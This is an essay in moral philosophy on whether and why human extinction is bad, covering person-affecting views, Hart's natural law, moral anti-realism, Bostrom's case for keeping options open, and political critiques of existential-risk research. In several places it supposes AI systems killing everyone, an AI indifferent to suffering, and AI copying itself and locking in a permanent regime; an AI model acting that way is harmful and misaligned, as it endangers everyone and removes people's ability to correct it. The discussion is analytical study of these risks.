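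We obviously have a duty to people who are already alive. To extend it beyond them, Schell appeals to future generations. He says that collective suicide would be wrong even if everyone alive agreed to it, because it would prevent innocent people, whom nobody had consulted, from ever existing. To separate this loss from the deaths of the living, he imagines a substance that sterilises everyone and does no other harm. But he also admits that extinction "doesn't seem to happen to anybody", because the living will be dead and the unborn can't miss their chance to exist. He still calls it a loss, which commits him to a further-loss view. Someone with a person-affecting view can accept everything he says about humanity as the source of worth and still deny that leaving the world empty wrongs anyone.

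Schell is more convincing when he rejects the opposite inference, from what one person may do to what humanity may do. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers argued in 1958 that it could be right to risk, and even to give up, the existence of all humanity to defend a free and worthwhile life. He was extending an idea that goes back to Socrates, who let Athens execute him rather than act against his conscience. Schell replies that Socrates died in the service of his city. A person can give up his life for others, but humanity includes all the others, so it has nobody to die for. In practice, a decision to sacrifice humanity would mean a few people killing the rest.

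### Is bare survival enough?

Jaspers was right, though, that people want more than to exist. Hou and Green say that survival must come before flourishing. But a government could keep a few thousand people alive in cells forever, and valuing would continue, since the prisoners would at least value getting out. It is hard to believe that this would preserve what most people hope to save by preventing extinction.

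Jonas seems to hold two conflicting views. He asks for the permanence of "genuine" human life and for a mankind worthy of the name, yet he also thinks humanity ought to go on even if unhappiness always outweighs happiness and immorality outweighs morality. If all that matters is that someone can value things or take responsibility, the prison may be good enough. But if the aim is a good life, preserving valuers is only part of it, and we also need an account of what makes a life good, which people hoped to avoid by appealing to survival.

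The best reply is that survival keeps other possibilities open. Schell observes that any political system can change and decay, whereas extinction is forever. Prisoners may escape, and their grandchildren may live well. This is a good reason to prefer grim survival to extinction, at least for people who care about those grandchildren, but only if there is a real chance of improvement. It has little force if a tyranny uses AI to make itself permanent, which Bostrom would count as an existential catastrophe even though people survived.

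An empty world would also satisfy some aims, contrary to Schell's claim that no human purpose can be fulfilled outside human life. A grandfather's wish that his grandchildren be free of pain after he dies can come true without him. Similarly, if every being that could suffer were gone, the wish that nothing should suffer would come true, although nobody would be there to feel relieved. Someone who valued only the absence of suffering could therefore do so sincerely without being committed to keeping valuers alive.

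Schell might answer that after extinction there would be no judge left to call the empty world good. But people can judge a lifeless place from a distance, as we do when we say that nothing suffers on the Moon. And if nobody could make such a judgement, nobody could call the empty world a loss either. A more effective reply, much like Leech's, is that almost no one values *only* the absence of suffering. This is true, but it relies on what people happen to care about and doesn't show that valuing as such commits them to keeping valuers alive.

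### Starting from the wish to live

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart started from what people happen to want. He was looking for the good sense in natural law, the old theory that human reason can discover principles that valid laws must conform to. The classical version held that everything in nature has a proper end, as an acorn's is to become an oak, and that people desire their own end because it is already theirs. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart discards the proper ends and keeps only the aim of survival. He treats people's general desire to live as "a mere contingent fact" that could have been otherwise.

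Survival still has a special place in his account. An overwhelming majority of people want to live even if it means terrible misery. Concepts such as danger, harm, disease and cure make sense only if we assume that wish. And anyone who asks how people should live together already assumes that they aim to live, because the question is about arrangements for continued existence, not the rules of "a suicide club".

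Given that aim, Hart uses five truisms about people and their surroundings to work out what any lasting society must have. People can easily injure and kill one another, so they need rules against violence. They are roughly equal in power, since even the strongest man has to sleep, so everyone has something to gain from mutual restraint. They are neither angels, who would need no such rules, nor devils, who would ignore them. Food and shelter are scarce, so society needs some form of property, and people who divide up the work of getting them must be able to rely on promises. Finally, some people will give in to the temptation to cheat, so there must be punishments. Hart calls these rules the "minimum content of natural law". They are necessary only as long as the truisms hold. If humans had shells that made them almost impossible to hurt, one obvious reason to forbid killing would disappear.

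Hou and Green ask a similar question about what a group needs to last, and they also list five things. Unlike them, Hart never claims to prove that people must want to last. He doesn't say that a person who wants to die is contradicting himself, and he doesn't infer that survival is valuable from the fact that other values require it. The objections to those claims therefore don't apply to him.

But people who want to live need not want everyone else to live. Hart stresses that a society can survive while protecting only some of its members, as slave-owning societies did. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would spare no such privileged group, so each person who wants to live has a reason to oppose this threat to everyone. In discussing his second truism, Hart also notes that if some people were immensely stronger than the rest, they might gain a lot from aggression and little from restraint.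 An AI system far more powerful than humans could be in that position, so people who want to live have a reason to stop anyone from building one, at least until they know how to make it safe.

Jonas's argument would bind everyone if there were an objective good, while Hart's works without one but binds only people who want to live. Suppose a woman of 85 learns that AI may wipe out humanity in 30 years, and that giving up some of her savings would lower the risk. Jonas's argument gives her a duty to help only if the existence of responsible beings is good whatever she thinks about it. A moral anti-realist, who denies that there are moral truths independent of what people think, feel or choose, will not accept that claim. Hart's argument starts from her wish to live, but that wish gives her no reason to give up her savings, because she expects to be dead in 30 years.

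## What if no moral claim is true, or no one knows which are?

Jonas feared that people who stopped believing in objective value would have nothing to base a norm on. For extinction, the worry is that if nothing is good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks, then human extinction isn't bad. A more cautious sceptic grants that some things may be objectively good but doubts that anyone knows which. She may ask why humanity should put survival first before finding out whether survival is good. Bostrom, however, uses this kind of doubt to argue for preventing extinction.

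### Ways of denying objective good

Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, feels or chooses. Anti-realists deny this in several ways. An *error theorist* thinks moral claims are meant to state such truths, but none of them does. A *subjectivist* thinks moral claims are about the attitudes or standards of the people who make them, so "extinction would be bad" can be true when said by someone whose standards condemn extinction. A *nihilist*, in the strong sense, thinks nothing matters. Some philosophers use "nihilism" for every kind of anti-realism, which makes it sound as though anyone who rejects objective good must think nothing matters.

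Anti-realism is a mainstream position among philosophers. In survey results that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, only 56.4% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned toward moral realism.

One of the best-known arguments against realism is the philosopher Sharon Street's "Darwinian dilemma", from 2006. Natural selection has had a large influence on what people value. If that influence had nothing to do with objective moral truths, it would be an enormous coincidence if our values matched them. If selection instead steered our ancestors towards the truths, biologists have missed something. Their usual explanation is that people value feeding their children because ancestors who did so left more descendants, whether or not it was objectively good. The value of survival looks especially exposed to this argument, since creatures that don't care about staying alive leave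 few descendants. (Concern for the species ten thousand years from now is a less obvious product of selection.)

Some realists can escape the dilemma. For example, someone who thinks that goodness *is* happiness can explain why animals evolved to seek it. The dilemma also doesn't give anyone a reason to stop valuing survival. A father who learns that evolution gave him his love for his daughter would have a reason to give it up only if his love had depended on a different explanation of where it came from.

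### Why not let everyone die?

If error theory is right, it is false that human extinction would be bad, but also false that it would be good or that people have a moral right to ignore it, because these are all moral claims. So error theory removes only the moral reasons to prevent extinction, and it gives no reason to welcome it.

The challenge is stronger if we grant that anti-realists will go on caring about extinction. Most people don't want everyone to die, and a theory about moral language won't change that. But if no moral fact supports the wish that humanity survive, it seems to have the same standing as a wish for strawberry ice cream. Preventing extinction takes money and years of people's working lives. If a pill could end a woman's concern about extinction, why shouldn't she take it and save herself the trouble? A realist can answer that she would stop noticing something important,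 but an anti-realist seems to have no such answer.

The anti-realist can reply that the woman doesn't want to take the pill. She judges it by her current concerns, and by those it would only leave her daughter with one fewer person looking out for her. Ice cream is different because someone who loses the craving loses nothing she wanted, whereas a mother who wants her daughter to live doesn't want this just to satisfy her own desire.

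The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a general version of this kind of reply. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve something she already cares about, or would come to care about by reasoning soundly from her current motivations. In his example, a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle that he thinks contains gin but that contains petrol. He has no reason to drink it, even though he thinks he does. Street similarly thinks that a person's reasons follow from her own values together with the facts. On either account, people can be badly wrong about their reasons. A man who loves his children may ignore AI because he assumes that the danger is science fiction. If the experts who put the risk at 10% are right, he has a strong reason to pay attention, whether or not anything is objectively good.

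Another reply, called life-valuable nihilism, is that there is no divine or eternal source of value, but people find and create values within their lives, through friendship, music or work. Its supporters reverse the religious objection to nihilism, arguing that caring makes sense only for things that can be harmed. If everyone's soul lived on in heaven, they say, killing everyone would do less damage than it appears to. They conclude that because each person lives only once and can't be replaced, people have a responsibility to fight whatever cuts lives short.

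This is a good answer to anyone who thinks mortal things can't matter. But the argument also relies on the claim that each person has infinite value, partly because her birth was so unlikely. Every well-shuffled pack of cards is in an order that has probably never occurred before, and nobody values it for that. Infinite value would also raise the same problem as Schell's infinite stakes, since one death would be as great a loss as eight billion. And saying that everyone has infinite value, whether or not anyone else cares about her, sounds a lot like a claim about objective good.

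The more useful part of the view is its emphasis on people who need help now, and on not sacrificing them for an abstract "all mankind". This is a strong reason not to let AI kill everyone, and an equally strong reason to treat a child who has malaria today. It gives little reason to mind that the world would be empty after extinction.

### What changes for an altruist

Suppose a woman who gives a tenth of her income to reduce the risk from AI comes to believe that moral realism is false. Many of the arguments that led her to give will still work. Peter Singer argued that someone who would save a drowning child in front of her should also give money to save children overseas. He framed this as an obligation, but the argument is just as strong when framed as an appeal to consistency. If she wants to be the kind of person who saves the child in the pond, she should ask whether distance makes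 any difference to her.

She may find her commitment easier to live with. Williams complained that utilitarianism leaves people no room for their own projects, because they must always do whatever produces the most good. But if she has chosen the aim of improving the world, it is one of her own projects, and no outside authority requires her to set the others aside. A chosen aim may fade, though, and then she can't tell herself that she is neglecting a duty that never depended on her choice.

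Anti-realism makes a bigger difference to how she should treat a theory that clashes with her intuitions. A realist who finds the Total View simple and elegant might accept the repugnant conclusion because it follows from the theory, as physicists accept strange results. He might also expect all sufficiently thoughtful people to reach the same theory eventually, which is unlikely if he has made many adjustments to his version to suit his own feelings. An anti-realist needn't expect everyone to agree, so she has more freedom to keep such adjustments. If she cares much more about living people than about possible ones, she can give each possible person a hundredth of the weight without having to show that this figure is correct.

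That adjustment would hardly affect the standard case, because a hundredth of 10¹⁶ lives is still 10¹⁴. She would avoid its conclusion only if her concern stopped growing in proportion to the number of lives, as many people's probably does. But an anti-realist can also adopt the Total View as her own aim, and Bostrom's calculation would then apply to her in full.

### Betting on realism

Someone who thinks moral realism is probably false might still decide to act as if it were true. The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2013 that if knowing a fact would give you a reason to act, then evidence for that fact already gives you some reason to act. For example, if there is a small chance that a mushroom is poisonous, you have some reason not to eat it. So anyone who thinks objective moral reasons might exist has at least a weak reason to do what those reasons would require.

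A weak reason can easily lose to a stronger one. To get a wager like Pascal's about God, we have to add that nothing matters at all unless realism is true. Suppose the altruist thinks there is only a 1% chance that it is. If M is what is at stake in that case, the expected value of acting as if realism were true is

0.01 × M + 0.99 × 0.

This is positive as long as the chance isn't zero. She seems to have nothing to lose by betting on realism, so she should prevent extinction if realism would require it.

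The wager's weak point is its assumption that nothing has any value if realism is false. Even then, her daughter's death would be as bad as anything can be by her own standards, which are the ones she would be using. Whether M outweighs what she already cares about depends on how objective reasons compare with her own aims, and neither realism nor anti-realism provides a way to compare them. Saying that objective reasons count for infinitely more assumes what the wager had to prove.

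In a 2013 paper, the philosopher William MacAskill raised a more technical problem. Someone who denies objective value thinks that actions have no objective value at all, rather than a value of zero. The second term in the calculation is then undefined, and so is the sum. This would affect anyone who gives anti-realism even a small chance of being true, including most realists.

The wager might still work for someone who cared only about doing what is objectively right, whatever that turned out to be. Few people seem to be like this. If the altruist became convinced that the objective good was collecting pebbles, she would probably keep looking after her daughter.

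She would also need to guess what the objective good is. The bet favours preventing extinction if the Total View is right and the future is likely to be good, but it favours letting humanity die out peacefully if David Benatar is right. Someone who can barely make sense of objective value is poorly placed to judge which view is more likely to be right. She could defer to philosophers who say they understand it, but they disagree with each other.

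*Beyond Existential Risk* mentions the milder idea that less would be at stake if realism were false, at least in decisions about how to use resources on a cosmic scale. The paper treats this idea as hard to assess, but it may well be true for some individuals. A mother's own aims give her plenty of reason to protect her daughter, but may give her little reason to want 10¹⁶ strangers to exist. The far future might then matter enormously if realism and the Total View are both true, and hardly at all otherwise. But she would still need a way to compare how much is at stake in the two cases.

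### Who is no longer making a mistake

Anti-realists can criticise people who get the facts wrong, reason badly or misunderstand what they themselves care about. But they can't say that someone who does none of these things, and still doesn't care whether humanity survives, is making a mistake. Street accepts this even for an imagined Caligula who is perfectly consistent and wants only to torture people. We can oppose him and lock him up, but we can't show him that he has overlooked a reason. A realist can say that he has, though this might not change his behaviour either.

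Very few people are completely indifferent to extinction, since that would mean caring about nobody now alive, themselves included. Disagreements about priority are much more common. Suppose two friends agree on the probability that AI will kill everyone and on what each donation would achieve, but one funds AI safety and the other buys mosquito nets. If there is an objectively correct weight for future lives, at least one of them may have it wrong, and they can argue about what it is. If there isn't, they can still check each other's arithmetic and look for inconsistencies. One of them might realise she had forgotten how much she cares about her future grandchildren. But they may still disagree after all that, because they care about different things.

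### Can a philosophical theory help cause extinction?

Even if anti-realism doesn't imply that extinction is acceptable, belief in it might still weaken people's will to survive. In *Risking human extinction* (1999), the philosopher John Leslie lists threats such as nuclear war, runaway greenhouse warming and the complete replacement of humans by computers, and ends the list with the work of philosophers who deny that anyone has a duty to keep humanity going. In *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010), he urges people to resist philosophers who say that extinction would be no tragedy.

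John Reilly's 1998 review in *The Long View* summarises the reasoning in Leslie's earlier book, *The End of the World*. Humanity's survival may require leaders to choose it deliberately, for instance when deciding whether to answer a nuclear strike or accept economic costs now to limit global warming. Leslie thinks the dominant ethical theories give them no rational grounds for choosing survival. He particularly criticises John Rawls's theory of justice, because a requirement to treat people fairly doesn't imply that a large population is better than none.

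This complaint is about what the theories recommend, and it doesn't show that anti-realism or relativism weakens the will to survive. Rawls's principles could be objectively true and still give nobody a duty to have descendants. A relativist, who thinks moral claims are true only relative to a culture or outlook, might belong to a culture whose members care intensely about continuing their family lines. Whether anti-realism makes people care less is a question for psychologists, and the answer may depend on how people encounter it. A student might stop giving to charity if her professor says that morality is nonsense, but carry on if the professor says that she is free to choose what to live for and that most moral arguments still work.

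Leslie's worry is most serious where survival depends on people's values and nobody's life is in danger. He points out that humanity would be extinct by 2400 if the whole world had the birth rate Germany had when he was writing. That decline wouldn't kill anyone, so people would need a reason other than fear of death to reverse it. But they don't need a theory about the value of future generations to oppose an AI system that would kill them.

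### Keeping options open

The more cautious sceptic thinks some things may be objectively good but doesn't know what they are. Bostrom agrees that our present understanding of value may be confused, and that we may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. He imagines a completely reliable genie offering humanity any future it wants. He thinks that even if everyone agreed on a wish, we would run a serious existential risk of choosing a future that looked ideal but turned out to be dismal.

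Bostrom concludes that humanity should protect its ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer towards it. This means reaching a time when people have more knowledge, better judgement, better technology and more ability to cooperate, without their values becoming corrupted. Humanity can't get there by standing still, and Bostrom compares it to a rocket in midair, which will crash if it uses up its fuel trying to hover. Extinction would permanently end the search for what is valuable, because nobody would be left to reverse it. If humanity survives, people could still decide, after long deliberation, that it should end, and Bostrom suggests that they should ideally have the means to end it.

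A simple model shows when this argument works. Let p be the probability that humanity's future would be good, with value V, and 1 − p the probability that it would be bad, with cost L. Let q be the probability that people in the bad case would recognise the problem and stop before much harm was done. If ending now has a value of zero, then continuing has an expected value of

pV − (1 − p)(1 − q)L.

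Suppose a good future is worth 10, a bad one is worth −10, and they are equally likely. Continuing is then worth 5 if people would always stop in time, and 0 if they would never stop. If the bad future is worth −20 instead, continuing is worthwhile only if people would stop in time more than half the time.

The ability to choose later is valuable only if the people or systems that have it would use it well. Unfortunately, the worst futures are probably the ones where people are least likely to stop doing harm. A society that depended on enslaving conscious machines might not free them even if a philosopher proved that they suffered. An AI system that didn't care about suffering would have even less reason to act on the proof.

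### Does there have to be something to find out?

Bostrom hopes that further thought will help people find "the truth about central normative issues", which sounds like realism. But people also keep their options open when they don't expect to discover an objective truth. An eighteen-year-old may put off choosing between nursing and the cello because she is unsure what she will want once she knows more, even if she doesn't believe that one career is objectively right for her. An anti-realist can be uncertain about morality in a similar way, by wondering what she would value with better information and plenty of time to think.

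But *how* her values change matters more to her. Suppose a vegetarian expects to be eating fish in ten years. If she expects to learn that fish feel no pain, she will want her future self to be free to eat them, but if she merely expects to become lazy, she may prefer to commit now to not eating them. A realist can ask which change would bring her closer to the truth, while an anti-realist has to ask which kinds of change she endorses. Bostrom's condition that humanity's values not be corrupted depends on a similar distinction. In some cases there may also be nothing to find out, because two equally careful ways of thinking would lead her to different values and nothing in her present values favours one over the other.

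The argument is weaker when strangers will make the choices. A realist can leave decisions to people in the year 3000 because they may know more about what is good. An anti-realist has reason to do so only if she cares what those people want, or expects that she would share their values after enough reflection. If she expects them to fill the galaxy with temples to a god she doesn't believe in, she has less reason to keep it available for them.

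### How much priority does uncertainty support?

Extinction is irreversible, which is a reason to avoid it, but that doesn't determine how much to spend. One approach is to calculate what we should do under each moral theory and weight each theory by how likely it is to be true.

Suppose a donor must choose between the two programmes described earlier, one that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million and one that certainly saves 10,000 people. She is 90% confident in an equivalence view that counts only the 8.3 billion people now alive, and 10% confident in the Total View, with 10¹⁶ possible future lives. If a life is worth the same amount on both theories, her 10% confidence in the Total View is enough to make the extinction programme worth about a billion lives to her, compared with 10,000 for the other programme.

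But *Beyond Existential Risk* lists other ways to compare theories. One is to assume that the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes is the same size on every theory. If, for simplicity, we treat survival as the best outcome and extinction as the worst, and set the difference between them at 1, the extinction programme is worth one millionth on both theories. Saving 10,000 people is worth 1.2 millionths on the equivalence view and almost nothing on the Total View, so the donor values it at about 1.08 millionths overall, slightly more than the extinction programme. If she were equally confident in the two theories, she would choose the extinction programme.

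Philosophers disagree about which method of comparison is right, and even about whether such comparisons make sense. Methods that let a theory dominate because more value is at stake under it also face the problem of fanaticism. However much value is at stake under one theory, a thousand times more might be at stake under a slightly less likely one, so the donor could end up following the most extreme theory she can imagine.

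### Survival without options

Survival protects people's ability to choose only if they remain free to choose. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes how AI could take that freedom away without killing anyone. A government might tell an AI system to enforce a constitution for ever. Unlike human officials, who die and whose successors change their minds, the system could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check against the originals that its goals hadn't changed. Even a fragile dictatorship could become permanent this way. A ruler who expected to keep power for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and AI able to do everything people can do might arrive before those ran out. According to the paper, some such lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction.

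The survivors might also fail to act on the truth about what is good. Future leaders who realised that moral arguments might change their minds could make sure they never heard those arguments, or commit their resources in advance so that changing their minds would make no difference. They could also hear the truth and not care.

To show how preventing extinction can conflict with keeping options open, the paper describes a hypothetical world where terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone with biological weapons this century. A strong world government would eliminate this risk, but it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and make every future century 5% less valuable. If a future with neither the government nor extinction has a value of 1, refusing the government has an expected value of 0.99 and accepting it has an expected value of 0.95. Bostrom's maxipok rule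 still favors accepting, because a 5% loss isn't drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom recognises much of the danger, since his definition of existential catastrophe covers an irreversibly dismal future. The disagreement is about permanent losses too small to meet that definition. A sceptic has particular reason to worry about such losses, because she may not know which small loss of diversity would remove the people who were right about morality.

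Some policies would keep options open more directly than a general effort to prevent extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and international agreements to slow the development of the most capable AI. For someone unsure what is good, funding work on a renewal clause might achieve more than spending the same amount on a tiny further reduction in extinction risk. That depends on how much risk remains. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, a renewal date thirty years away may well come too late.

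## Whose survival is meant by the survival of humanity?

Bostrom wants humanity to survive long enough to work out what is valuable. His political critics ask who would get to take part in working that out. They suspect that a small group of philosophers, engineers and donors has already decided what humanity's future should contain and describes any threat to that future as a threat to everyone.

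This suspicion is older than the debate about AI. Between the world wars, the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, warned that states invoke humanity to serve their own power. He argued that if one side in a war claims to fight for humanity, it treats the other side as humanity's enemy and is likely to show its soldiers little mercy. The philosopher Theodor Adorno, who fled the Nazis, thought "humanity" could become jargon that makes self-interest look like public service while some people go hungry and others have too much. Schuster and Woods (2021) apply Adorno's complaint to Bostrom in *Endgame Philosophy*.

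People can invoke a good aim for bad reasons, so none of this shows that preventing extinction is a bad aim. It is fairer to test each criticism against the most minimal version of the aim, that AI should kill no one, which does not involve space colonies or 10¹⁶ future lives. The critics object to how researchers define the risk, how they rank it among other harms, what they propose to do about it, and who the researchers are. An objection to one of these may not apply to the minimal aim.

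### Catastrophes in which nobody dies

Suppose people live well and fairly on Earth for another billion years, with about the technology they have now. This would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because humanity would never reach "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature.

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, think many people would find it odd to class that future with a nuclear war that kills everyone. They were insiders when the first version of their argument came out in 2021. Cremer worked at the institute Bostrom founded in Oxford, and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They blame a "techno-utopian approach" for this classification, and say it combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the belief that it is worth exploring ways of living beyond human biology, such as in enhanced bodies or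 as minds that run on computers. Total utilitarianism is the belief that people ought to act on the Total View. Strong longtermism is the belief that, at least in some situations, people ought to do whatever they expect to be best for the very distant future.

Cremer and Kemp think few people hold all three. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and total utilitarians are a smaller group among them. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90% of the 760 who replied were men, and their median age was in the early thirties. This evidence is indirect, since we can't tell from a club's membership how many outsiders would agree with it. Cremer and Kemp want surveys of the wider public. They also accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they worry about relying on one when nobody knows which view is right.

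Ord tries to avoid the problem by defining an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's long-term potential, without saying what that potential is. He wants humanity to first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" to discuss what to do with the future. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't tell what threatens their potential until they know what it is. Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe, but someone who cares mainly about equality or virtue may not see why.

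The definition can change what people should do about AI. Under Bostrom's definition, the international ban that Krueger wants would itself be an existential catastrophe if it permanently kept humanity from technological maturity, even if AI killed no one. In The Good Robot's podcast interview *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, the guests find it ironic that the field treats superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as both the worst danger and the way to fulfil humanity's potential.

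This is a serious objection to the definition, but not to the bare aim of preventing extinction. Cremer and Kemp write that most people would probably agree to avoid extinction, and that the disagreement starts when people say which futures are worth protecting. They want researchers to study how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be and what a good society looks like. Advocates of prevention who did this would have to give up some of their best-known numbers. Journalists often report Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century as the chance of extinction, but it includes futures in which people survive, so someone who only wants AI not to kill anyone can't use it.

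The aim of preventing extinction also doesn't require all humans to have the same interests. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, objects that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in his book on keeping AI under control, assumes that human interests are universal and free of conflict. Landlords and tenants would give an AI system different instructions about rent, so a promise to align it with "human interests" hides a choice between them. That objection doesn't apply to preventing extinction, since neither group wants the system to kill them.

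### Is genocide a "ripple"?

In a 2002 essay, Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He classed a genocide that wipes out a people as "terminal" but only "local", and noted that this had happened to several American Indian nations. Such genocides, like the world wars and the Black Death, didn't count as existential because humanity as a whole survived. Bostrom called these events tragic for the people immediately affected, but wrote that from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He later printed a graph of world population and remarked that two world wars and the Holocaust scarcely register on it.

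Schuster and Woods find this callous. They also think it misunderstands genocide, whose perpetrators try to remove some ways of being human from the Earth for good. That looks like the permanent loss of potential that Bostrom's own definition covers. Bostrom could answer that the loss of one people leaves most of humanity's potential intact. But he would then need to say how much of that potential one people carried, which nobody knows how to measure.

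How small a genocide looks beside extinction also depends on which lives are counted. If only the 8.3 billion people now alive count, preventing a genocide that would kill six million people is worth as much as cutting the risk of extinction by about 0.07 percentage points. If 10¹⁶ possible lives count too, it is worth less than cutting that risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Genocides look negligible only on the second calculation. Someone who wants AI to kill no one, and has no view about possible people, will use the first. She will still think extinction is worse, because it would kill more people, but she can give every victim of a genocide the same weight as every victim of AI.

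Counting deaths leaves out part of what a genocide destroys, since a people can lose its land and way of life while many of its members survive. Schuster and Woods quote the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who observes that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others dread about climate change. Colonialism brought them ecosystem collapse, economic ruin, forced relocation and cultural breakdown. Whyte adds that they already see themselves as living after an apocalypse. Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury likewise argue that many peoples' worlds have already ended. Bostrom dates human-made existential risk from 1945, when nuclear weapons arrived. Whyte thinks that treating the present danger as unprecedented in this way obscures earlier catastrophes and what the survivors learned from them.

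That seems right, but it doesn't make extinction less bad for the peoples Whyte has in mind. They would die too, and whatever knowledge they had managed to save would be lost. His point weakens one argument for putting AI first, because someone who wants to stop worlds from ending, in his sense, might reasonably start with one that is ending now, for example by helping a community keep its land.

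*The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) argues that the usual ranking does harm today. Crary accuses the prominent longtermists Ord and MacAskill of treating global heating as less urgent than AI because some people would probably survive it, even if billions died. Climate change is already killing people and driving them from their homes, and the harm falls mostly on groups that past injustice left vulnerable.

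Much of Crary's criticism is about giving future people so much weight that present suffering is overlooked. An AI system that killed everyone within ten years would cause the kind of near-term death she accuses longtermists of neglecting. But her deeper objection also applies to people who count only the living. She denies that anyone can discover what is right by adding up wellbeing from no particular standpoint, because the sum leaves out who has wronged whom.

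Suppose a mining company has poisoned a village's river. The company still has to clean the river if it gives the money to an AI safety institute instead, even if the institute would save more lives on average. If that is right, people owe some things to particular others before they ask where their money would do the most good, and these duties limit the priority of preventing extinction, however terrible extinction would be.

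Schuster and Woods go further in another chapter of the same book, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*. They write that reducing existential risk makes sense only through confronting concrete suffering, such as that caused by colonialism and racism. This claim seems too strong. An engineered virus could kill everyone in a world without racism, and a laboratory that stopped the virus would protect people even if it did nothing about injustice.

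### Does talk of extinction crowd out other harms?

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics who say this often mean the risks from biased software, or from police who use AI against vulnerable groups.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into steps. Talk of extinction supposedly increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, and lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks. These effects then supposedly distract people from present harms. Each step needs its own evidence. Even without talk of extinction, investors may fund AI because they expect a profit, and a parliament may invite an executive because she runs a huge company.

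There is good evidence that warnings about existential risk don't distract individuals from AI's current harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate risks than the existential ones. Headlines about existential risk made them worry more about catastrophe but no less about current harms, according to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Hoes said in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

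But although a reader can worry about two problems at once, a ministry has to divide its money between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) gives examples of extinction talk influencing policy. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated that year's warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. Bengio, who had signed the warning, later chaired a working group on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In California, the group that published the warning helped draft a bill that would have required safety tests and made AI companies legally liable, but the governor rejected it.

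These examples show that talk of extinction has influence. To show that it also displaced something, a critic would need to find a law or a grant that officials would otherwise have approved. The California bill also counts against the view that such talk mainly serves AI companies, since the bill would have made them run tests and exposed them to lawsuits.

The public may be harder to mobilise. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction haven't produced sustained public campaigns, and that concern rises when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Some of the researchers work for advocacy groups, so they have a practical interest in what mobilises people. If they are right, talk of extinction may affect policy mainly through experts and officials, so it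 matters more who those people are and what they recommend.

None of this gives anyone a reason to let AI kill people. At most, it shows that campaigners should watch what their campaign leads people to neglect.

### What people might do in humanity's name

Fear of extinction can make harsh measures look reasonable. Cremer and Kemp describe how governments use emergencies to gain powers and then keep them. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it underpins much of the country's surveillance network. Nuclear weapons led to a system in which the president alone can order an attack that would kill tens of millions. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments had more emergency provisions and used them, even allowing for the size and severity of the disaster. That is only a correlation,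 and governments may use more powers when a disaster is worse in ways the researchers didn't measure.

They are particularly worried about two of Bostrom's proposals. In one, he imagines a technology that would let almost anyone devastate civilisation, and considers making everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Officials would monitor the tags and could send police or drones. In the other, he argues that if a state goes ahead with a technology that threatens extinction, and no treaty controls it, other states should treat this as aggression and may violate that state's sovereignty to stop it.

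Schmitt's warning fits the second proposal well. A government that bombed a rival's data centres could say it was defending humanity, and might believe it, while also destroying its main competitor. Kerry Mackereth, a host of The Good Robot, observes that discussions of AI often cast China as the threat and white men in Silicon Valley as the people at risk. But an AI system that might kill everyone differs from the enemies Schmitt had in mind, because it could threaten both sides in a war. If both governments believed this, they would have a reason to cooperate that they lack when each faces only the other's army.

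Even someone with the narrower aim that AI kill no one has to say which methods she would refuse to use, as Schell did when he ruled out crimes. A politician who wants to frighten people into giving up their rights doesn't need the Total View, because "it will kill you and your children" works much better.

Cremer and Kemp would rather stop dangerous technologies than watch everyone who might misuse them. They criticize Ord for considering AI the greatest existential risk of the coming century yet recommending research into safe advanced AI instead of delaying or halting development. A 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification seems to have curtailed further research, and Cremer and Kemp cite it against the common assumption in the field that nobody can hold back a powerful technology for long. A ban on advanced AI would probably need some surveillance too, since inspectors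 would have to check who was training large systems. But they would mostly be watching companies and governments, which is less frightening than making everyone wear a camera.

The other safeguard they propose is democracy. They want assemblies of ordinary citizens to debate which risks are worth taking and approve policies before experts' advice takes effect. They think such a group would almost certainly refuse to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a galactic utopia, because its members could be among those sacrificed. Democracies also tend to prevent famines.

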